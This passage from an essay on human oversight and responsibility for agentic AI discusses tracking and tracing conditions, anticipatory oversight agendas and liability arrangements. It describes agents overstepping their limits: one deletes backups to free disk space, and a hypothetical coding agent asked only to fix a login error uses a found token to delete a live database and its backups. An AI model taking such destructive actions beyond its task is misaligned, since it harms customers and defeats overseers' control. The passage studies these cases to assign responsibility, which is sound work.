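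Each of these arrangements puts someone in charge on paper. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for whether people really have control over an automated system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain them like this:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if the reasons were different, its behaviour would be different too.
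- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

The warehouse arm fails the first test because the glossy cartons were a good reason to slow down, and it carried on as before. It arguably passes the second because the manager understood the risk and could have acted on it. If nobody in the building had understood the gripper, the arm would have failed both tests.

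Tracking is hard to judge because people have reasons at different levels. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio separate close reasons, such as braking for this pedestrian, from distant ones, such as wanting to get home safely rather than quickly. A system can respond perfectly to the close reasons and miss the distant ones. The agent that deleted old backups to free disk space did what the task required, but it did not respond to the company's more distant reason for keeping them, which was to be able to recover from a failure.

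The test also needs a standard for which reasons count. A packing line that speeds up whenever the manager wants a bonus tracks his reasons closely. Herman Veluwenkamp therefore argues that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, whether or not those reasons motivate them. But if anyone's good reasons will do, an investigator can no longer use tracking to identify who controlled the system. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons are attached to roles. Everyone has a reason to keep visitors safe, for example, but doing so is part of the warehouse manager's job.

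Used this way, the two tests are good questions to ask before an installation starts. They set no threshold for how closely a system must track a reason or how much one person must understand, so a company could easily persuade itself that its arrangement passes.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues build a fuller proposal on tracking. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing its overall results comes too late to prevent some harms. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's appointments. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. She could not have seen this pattern from any single refusal.

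Their remedy is to do much of the overseeing in advance. The person in charge, whom they call the principal, writes an agenda that covers four things:

- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first
- what it may and may not do
- which values and duties it should weigh when the rules run out
- when it must stop and hand over to a person

After the agent has worked for a while, she reads the record, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The agenda must also affect what the agent does, through its training, its permissions or outside controls. If nobody can make a risky system follow an agenda, or check whether it has, Baum and colleagues think the company should not deploy it yet.

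The most controversial part concerns who is answerable after an accident. If the agenda was reasonable and the principal did everything her role required, Baum and colleagues still hold that she owes the people affected an explanation, though she may not deserve any blame. If she wrote the agenda carelessly or never read the record, she may be to blame as well. If the system did not follow a reasonable agenda, its developer is answerable. Sometimes the principal and the developer are both answerable, and each owes a full explanation.

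This conflicts with the account by Porter and colleagues, who say that a person is answerable only if she could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The philosopher David Shoemaker makes a similar objection. He says that to answer for an action, someone must have had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has if the harm was unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, even if she could not foresee the particular accident.

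Kiener's reply works well for a principal who had a say over the precautions. The integrator knew that about 40 picks in 1,000 would fail, so it is fair to ask what she did about it, even after an accident that no reasonable fence would have stopped. The reply works less well for an engineer whose manager wrote the agenda and told her to supervise it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer or regulator may limit what the principal can write, but they treat this as a condition outside their theory, even though it will be the usual situation in most companies.

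Being answerable without blame may also be less comfortable in practice than in theory. SmarterArticles describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which companies expected workers to justify AI decisions they had not made. This duty tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer when workers could not keep learning from the people they explained the decisions to. Similarly, managers at the Israeli cheese factory moved quickly from asking about an operator's decision to blaming him for it. A company that adopts this scheme would need to keep the meeting where an employee explains an accident separate from the one where it decides on her pay.

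The proposal also assumes a single human principal, so it leaves out common situations in which several managers share oversight, agents negotiate with each other, or the principal is itself a company. It does not specify who compensates the victim. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", which looks like control but changes nothing. They reply that a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection examines patterns, so outsiders with access to the documents can at least tell the difference.

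### One coding team under three arrangements

Suppose a software company with eight engineers and 40 coding agents sells a booking system to small rental firms. An engineer asks one agent only to fix a login error. One night, while working on a test copy, the agent finds an access token in an old file and uses it to delete the live database and the backups. The customers lose €400,000 in bookings.

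The company could have assigned responsibility in any of three ways. The third requires a new law, which in this case would make the deployer pay for business losses as well as injuries.

| | One owner for the system | Earned autonomy | Company liable regardless of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The head of engineering | Whoever approved the agent's move to unsupervised work | The company |
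| For what | The agents' number, access and checks | Whether the evidence justified the move | The customers' €400,000 |
| Powers needed | To withdraw tokens, reduce the number of agents and pay for separate backups | To demand tests and return agents to closer supervision | To choose its tools, buy insurance and claim a share from suppliers |
| What it could have changed | Someone might have listed the tokens and removed this one | The agent might have spent longer on work that people checked | The company would have had more reason to pay for separate backups |
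| Main weakness | She may have the title without the budget | A clean record says little about a rare deletion | It does not say who inside the company should act |

The first arrangement probably had the best chance of preventing this accident, because it gives someone a reason to look for forgotten tokens. Earned autonomy might have failed completely, because the agent could have finished thousands of small fixes without a fault before it came across the file. Only strict liability guarantees the customers a claim without proof of carelessness, provided the company is still solvent.

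These approaches can also work together. If the company knows it will pay for a deletion, its directors have a reason to give the head of engineering the budget she asks for. She can then set the stages through which agents earn more freedom, without letting them delete live data at any stage.

Under each arrangement, the engineer who set the task would still have to explain what she asked the agent to do. She would deserve blame only if she had left the token in the file, or had known it was there and kept quiet.
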